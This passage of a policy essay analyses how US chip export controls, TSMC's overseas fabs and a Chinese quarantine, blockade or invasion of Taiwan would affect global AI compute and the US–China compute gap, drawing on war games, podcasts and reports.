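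ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* of August 2025 discussed Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip designed to stay just within the export rules. In it, Schneider said that China's position in AI hardware would be "about the 12th thing" on a Chinese leader's mind when deciding on war. The leader would think first about whether the army was corrupt, what was happening in Taipei, and whether the United States and Japan would fight. Schneider called technology analysts myopic and found it bizarre to imagine Beijing starting a world war because it was missing out on AI.

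The ranking is persuasive, but the joke about starting a world war misses Thompson's main point, which was that China would lose a reason for holding back. That is a much weaker claim than that a chip shortage would make China attack. Schneider's ridicule applies better to Thompson's other argument, that an American lead in military AI might persuade Beijing to move sooner. Schneider and Thompson nearly agree on the weaker claim. When Lennart Heim said he accepted the argument "on the margin", Schneider replied that maybe it was true there, a little.

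Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, objected to Thompson's account of the facts. Most of the advanced chips that Taiwan sold to China in 2025 were for smartphones and personal computers, so controls on AI chips had not affected most of the trade. Heim confirmed that nearly every Chinese company could still use TSMC for anything except AI processors. If dependence on TSMC restrains Beijing at all, much of that dependence remained.

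Washington also probably couldn't restore the dependence it has ended. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, partly on the theory that Chinese companies would become addicted to American technology. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the H200, Schneider said this wouldn't work because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were unlikely to bet their future on Nvidia's chips when politicians in both parties had doubts about the sales and Trump might change his mind. According to the show notes of Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 78* (2025), he argued the same month that a "Goldilocks strategy" of controlled chip dependency fails.

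On the H200 episode, Schneider's guest Dmitri Alperovitch, of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, said "Chips aren't cocaine" and pointed out that Google and Amazon had moved much of their work from Nvidia's processors to their own within months. But TSMC also makes Google's and Amazon's processors, so the example shows only that customers can leave Nvidia, which is much easier than leaving TSMC. A Chinese company that switches from Nvidia to Huawei has to rely on SMIC's older processes and limited output.

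Schneider's point about trust is stronger. Pham and Scholten discuss a theory that supports it, the political scientist Dale Copeland's view that trade keeps the peace only when leaders expect it to continue. Thompson's plan would have worked better before 2018, because China has since seen the US cut off Huawei. New sales might now give China more chips without giving it much more reason to spare Taiwan.

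American policy has since moved further from that plan. New US rules took effect on 19 November 2026, and TSMC told affected Chinese chip designers that it would halt their orders at 16 nm and below unless they obtained American export licences. AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that these customers can generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips if they use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Before the new rules, TSMC could check a Chinese design itself and accept it if it was weak enough. The rules now presume that an advanced design falls under the controls, and the US list of approved designers includes no mainland Chinese companies.

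The rules weaken Miller's objection, because they can also apply to advanced chips unrelated to AI. But China still depends on Taiwan. The approved list includes MediaTek, a Taiwanese company whose processors many Chinese phone makers use. Washington had also cleared H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies by mid-2026, according to Pham and Scholten. China can still buy some of the chips that TSMC makes for foreign companies, while its own designers lose access to the newer processes. If Thompson is right, Beijing has somewhat less reason to protect TSMC than it had in October, but if Schneider is right, this will hardly affect a decision about war.

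### What overseas fabs do to the shield

TSMC's expansion in Arizona raises the same problem on the American side. Pham and Scholten argue that the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan if it could make enough chips at home. They object to moving the whole supply chain to America, but not to the Arizona fabs themselves, which still depend on suppliers in several allied countries. That distinction is sensible for protecting the suppliers' leverage, but it doesn't fully answer Schneider's worry, because once Arizona can supply enough finished chips, Americans will need Taiwan less, even if the chipmaking machines still come from the Netherlands.

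In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) worry more about the years before that happens. If China wanted to slow American AI, cutting off Taiwan's chips would do the most damage while the United States had no substitute, and they doubt it will have much independence from Taiwan before 2030. New fabs abroad could therefore give Beijing a reason to act before American dependence falls. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say politics will remain China's main consideration, and they list good reasons for Xi to wait, including a weak economy and doubts about the army. American dependence may also last longer than they expected, since TSMC is adding capacity in Taiwan too.

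Lyle Goldstein fears that the investment will have the opposite effect on Washington. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, welcomes the new factories but suspects they may come to look like a "large bribe" to secure American protection. He doesn't think protecting TSMC's plants in Taiwan could justify fighting a nuclear-armed China. His objection is more about what the United States should do than about whether the shield works. If TSMC's money did draw Washington into defending Taiwan, and Beijing could see that in advance, the shield would be working as its supporters intend.

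Which of these effects is stronger probably depends on the date. TSMC plans to be able to package chips in Arizona before 2029. Until it can, the new fabs give American companies a larger stake in TSMC, but those companies still depend on Taiwan. After that, they should start to need Taiwan less, although the business ties will remain. A president who wanted to stay out of a war would then find that decision easier to explain.

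## What a quarantine, blockade or invasion would do to AI compute

A quarantine would gradually weaken Taiwan's chip industry by restricting its fuel supply. A blockade would probably stop it within about two months, and an invasion within days. In all three cases AI companies would keep the chips they already own, so they would mainly lose growth.

### A quarantine

Chinese coast guard inspectors could hold up the ships that fuel Taiwan's power stations. Taiwan imports about 98 percent of its energy, according to FDD's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025). Almost half of its electricity comes from liquefied natural gas (LNG) and another 30 percent from coal. The island can store a few months' worth of coal but only a few weeks' worth of gas, and it has just three main LNG terminals. Inspectors could put pressure on the whole economy by delaying fairly few tankers.

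They might not have to board many ships. Hanacek and Richards, in *Asymmetric Spending*, point to the Strait of Hormuz, where shipping was recently disrupted without mass sinkings because owners, insurers or crews can decide a trip isn't worth the risk. But ships in Hormuz faced actual strikes, while a quarantine would start with paperwork. Shipowners might put up with inspections for months if Beijing took care not to frighten them.

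TSMC could work more or less normally at first and keep flying out finished chips. If gas tankers stayed away for several weeks, the government would have to ration electricity, and would probably cut off many other users before the fabs. AI companies might then get fewer chips or get them late.

All this assumes that Beijing leaves air freight alone. At a 2025 event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, former US Pacific Fleet commander Scott Swift discussed possible pretexts for a quarantine. He said one could be alleged violations of China's laws on making or exporting chips (transcript in CSIS, *Report Launch*, 2025). Inspectors would then have a reason to target the chips themselves.

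### A blockade

In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the global economy. Taiwan's economy ministry dismissed the warning and said the chip supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry may be right about a mild quarantine, but research on a full blockade supports Gelsinger's warning.

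Cancian (2025), in *Lights Out?*, describes 26 war games that CSIS ran about a blockade in 2028. Players took weekly turns, for up to 20 weeks. After each turn, models worked out which merchant ships were available, how many got through, and what their cargo did for Taiwan's electricity and economy. China had four levels of escalation:

- boarding ships with its coast guard and maritime militia
- using submarines and mines
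- openly attacking ships and their escorts near Taiwan
- fighting a wider war.

Taiwan and the United States also had four levels, from Taiwan defending only the waters near its coast to American strikes on the Chinese mainland. The organisers fixed both sides' levels in 21 games and let the players choose in the other five.

In every CSIS scenario, Taiwan's gas ran out after about 10 days. Without new deliveries, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted 20. CSIS also calculated that if no imports arrived at all, electricity production would fall to 20 percent of normal by week nine, enough only for emergency services. At that level, all manufacturing stops, including chipmaking, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

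Preparation makes a large difference. The CSIS presenters said that with bigger fuel stocks and other measures, Taiwan would still have about 80 percent of its electricity in week eight. If it moved further away from coal and nuclear power and relied more on gas, it would have only 20 percent by then. But CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* warns that China could bomb the fuel stocks.

DIGITIMES reported in 2024 that a blockade of more than three months could stop production even if the power stayed on, because some of the chemicals and gases the fabs use expire.

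A shortage of fuel for electricity would probably limit the chip supply more than the difficulty of getting foreign memory in and finished processors out. Cancian calculates that Taiwan would need about 43,000 tons of supplies a day for bare subsistence, far more than smugglers could bring. But one of the semi-submersible boats that drug smugglers use carries about five tons, which is a trivial amount of coal but could be thousands of packaged processors.

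American help could restore Taiwan's electricity, but with heavy losses. In one game, US and Taiwanese convoys sailed from Japan under Chinese attack. Electricity fell to 35 percent of normal and recovered by week 20, but the convoys lost more than a hundred merchant ships. When the United States stayed out, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40 percent of the ships bound for Taiwan. Taiwan could beat China's coast guard and militia on its own, but not the Chinese navy. Two of the five games without fixed levels ended with American missiles hitting the mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

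CSIS assumed throughout that Taiwan would resist. If Taiwan gave in after a month, the fabs would probably be idle but intact. Chip production might then recover sooner than after a long, successful defence, but Beijing would have a say in who got the chips.

### An invasion

CSIS had also studied an invasion earlier. In the only game it played with Taiwan fighting alone, China destroyed Taiwan's armed forces and occupied Taipei. Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, tested that result in 2023 and 2024 in a series of games that allowed for some outside help. McKinney, Oltman and Conception summarised those games for ChinaTalk in 2025 in *Closing the Taiwan Strait Deterrence Gap*.

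These games confirmed that China could win against Taiwan's present forces, but with significant losses. A redesigned Taiwanese military stopped the invasion, and in some games destroyed up to 75 percent of China's amphibious forces. In the earlier CSIS game, Taiwan sank only 16 percent of the amphibious ships. The new equipment would cost about $14.6 billion, nearly half of it for air defence and the rest mainly for drones, missiles, and small manned and unmanned boats. For comparison, Taiwan plans to spend about $1 billion on each of eight submarines.

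The 75 percent figure is the top of the range, and McKinney and colleagues are arguing for a particular set of purchases, but their estimate is still useful evidence that the result depends on what Taiwan buys. Even a Taiwanese victory could be a disaster for the chip supply. China's plan begins with missile and air strikes on command centres, airfields and logistics centres before any troops land. Taiwan could sink the invasion fleet and still lack the electricity, transport and staff to run its fabs.

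McKinney had given ChinaTalk a simpler argument in 2024 for why an invasion is hard. When American planners considered taking Taiwan from Japan in 1944, they wanted three attackers for each of the 98,000 defenders, or close to 300,000 troops, and they decided against it. Taiwan now has 169,000 active troops, so China would need to land about 500,000 at the same ratio. McKinney said it would have to land 50,000 a day while losing many of them on the way.

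He added that if Taiwan turned its 1.5 million former conscripts into a real reserve, China would need to land 6 million. The ratio gives about 5 million, but either number is larger than the whole Chinese military, so the error doesn't affect his conclusion. A bigger weakness is that the ratio counts only people. It leaves out drones and missiles, and the possibility that Taiwan's government surrenders well before China has landed the full force.

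Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, is sceptical of any attempt to predict the winner. According to the show notes for ChinaTalk's *War in Taiwan*, he told Schneider that two sports teams can play each other twice in the same year and get different results. The title of his paper says that "no one really knows" whether China can take Taiwan. Schneider concluded that Beijing would want a very high chance of success before it acted. The uncertainty about who would win matters less to AI companies, because either result would probably stop the fabs for a long time.

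### How far would the world fall behind?

Chips in data centres outside Taiwan would keep running. A cut-off would stop the yearly additions, which have been growing very fast.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in 2025 that Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as its best chip three years earlier, and that he expected the number of chips to grow by about 25 percent a year. At those rates, the computing power Nvidia sells roughly doubles every year. Nvidia's plans up to 2027 imply growth closer to tripling each year. If such growth continues for several years, total installed computing power grows at about the same rate.

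The table is this reference's own illustration, not a forecast. It shows how far the world's AI compute would fall below its expected level if Taiwan's output stopped completely, or if half the expected new chips still arrived.

| Time since the cut-off | Total loss, stock doubling yearly | Half lost, stock doubling yearly | Total loss, stock tripling yearly | Half lost, stock tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
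| 6 months | 29% | 15% | 42% | 21% |
| 12 months | 50% | 25% | 67% | 33% |
| 24 months | 75% | 38% | 89% | 44% |

For example, a stock of 100 that doubles every year should reach 200 after 12 months. If no new chips arrive, it stays at 100, 50 percent below the expected level. If half of the expected new chips arrive, it reaches 150, 25 percent below.

The calculation assumes Taiwan is the only source of new AI chips, which slightly exaggerates the loss. It also leaves out chips already on their way to data centres, which would reduce the loss in the first few months, and the failure of old chips, which would increase it in later months.

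AI companies would have to divide a nearly fixed stock of compute between research and serving customers. Schneider has pointed out that training a model takes far less compute than delivering it to users at scale, so companies could keep training new models if they served fewer people or charged more.

Those models would probably keep improving, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a long shortage would also slow algorithmic progress, though nobody can say by how much.

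### The lead over China

In *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a mid-2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, Schneider said the rest of the world had 10 to 12 times as much AI compute as China. He applied this ratio to both chip production and the compute each side can use. ChinaTalk's own analysts estimate that China has one-eighth of the total, which implies a ratio of only 7 to 1, so Schneider's figure may be a little high.

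Schneider expected a ratio of between 10 to 1 and 13 to 1 to last for five years, based on a comparison of what TSMC, Samsung and Intel can make with what Huawei and SMIC can make. The forecast therefore assumes that Taiwan keeps producing chips.

McGuire said a war would cut America's supply of AI chips more than China's, because American chips come mostly from Taiwan, while Chinese ones, though worse and far fewer, now come from China's own fabs. If Taiwan's output stopped, China could soon be adding more AI compute each year than the rest of the world combined.

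The lead in installed chips would last longer. Continuing the same illustration, suppose the rest of the world has 11 times China's stock and both stocks double every year until the cut-off, when the rest of the world's stock stops growing. If China's own factories could keep its stock doubling, the ratio would fall to 5.5 to 1 after a year and about 2.8 to 1 after two. If they could supply only half of that growth, it would be about 7 to 1 after a year and 4.4 to 1 after two.

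The slower case is more likely because China's system still depends on foreign memory and tools. According to McGuire, its biggest constraint was high-bandwidth memory. Foreign supplies had stopped, Chinese companies were using up their stockpiles, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT was struggling to make a modern version. China's fabs also bought many foreign tools, which would surely become much harder to get in a war.

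China still relies on TSMC for phone processors, and McGuire said that many BYD cars use 4 nm chips for driver assistance. If those supplies ended, phone and car companies would want space on the Chinese production lines that make Huawei's AI chips. Chinese companies would probably also lose access to the Nvidia chips they rent in foreign data centres. The compute gap could therefore widen in the first weeks of a war, before China's own production began to narrow it.

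### Could AI itself cause the war?

If AI becomes decisive for national power, a government that was falling behind might attack to stop its rival from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). Schneider raised this idea with Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. Horowitz answered that it rests on three doubtful assumptions:

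- AGI is a finish line, and a country's capabilities jump as soon as it gets there.
- Coming second is worthless, because the winner's advantage cancels out everything the loser has.
- The attacker can see its rival's progress well enough to know what to hit and when.

Horowitz argued that a leader with even slight doubts about these assumptions would do better to try to catch up than to attack a nuclear power. Schneider said the first and third objections convinced him. He then mentioned how quickly the Chinese company DeepSeek had caught up with American models, though this is evidence for the second objection.

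Schneider thought sabotage and assassinations, like those in the long conflict between Israel and Iran, were a more realistic danger. Horowitz replied that AI companies already face constant cyberattacks, and that destroying one data centre would achieve little because there are so many others.

That last point doesn't apply to Taiwan, because most of the world's AI chips pass through a small number of buildings whose locations everyone knows. But attacking them would be a poor way to stop a rival on the verge of AGI, since the rival would keep every chip it already had and the damage would take a year or more to build up. To see an attack as worthwhile, Beijing would have to believe both that AGI was decisive and that it was still years away, in which case it would also have time to try something less dangerous.

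Schneider said on Unsupervised Learning in December 2025 that domestic politics drives the risk of an invasion more than AGI does. In his earlier conversation with Horowitz and Joshi, he had also called politics a far bigger factor than TSMC, and Horowitz agreed that broader social and political factors would decide whether an invasion happens.

If they are right, a war could easily begin before either government takes AGI seriously. In the CFR episode, Schneider said that Chinese leaders still saw AI as a normal technology, although he thought a frightening incident could quickly change their minds. A forecast of AI progress that includes only a war over AI therefore leaves out the more likely kind, in which Beijing acts for older political reasons and the loss of chips is a side effect. Leaders might then begin taking AGI seriously during the fighting, when it would be much easier to order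 attacks on the other side's remaining fabs and data centres.
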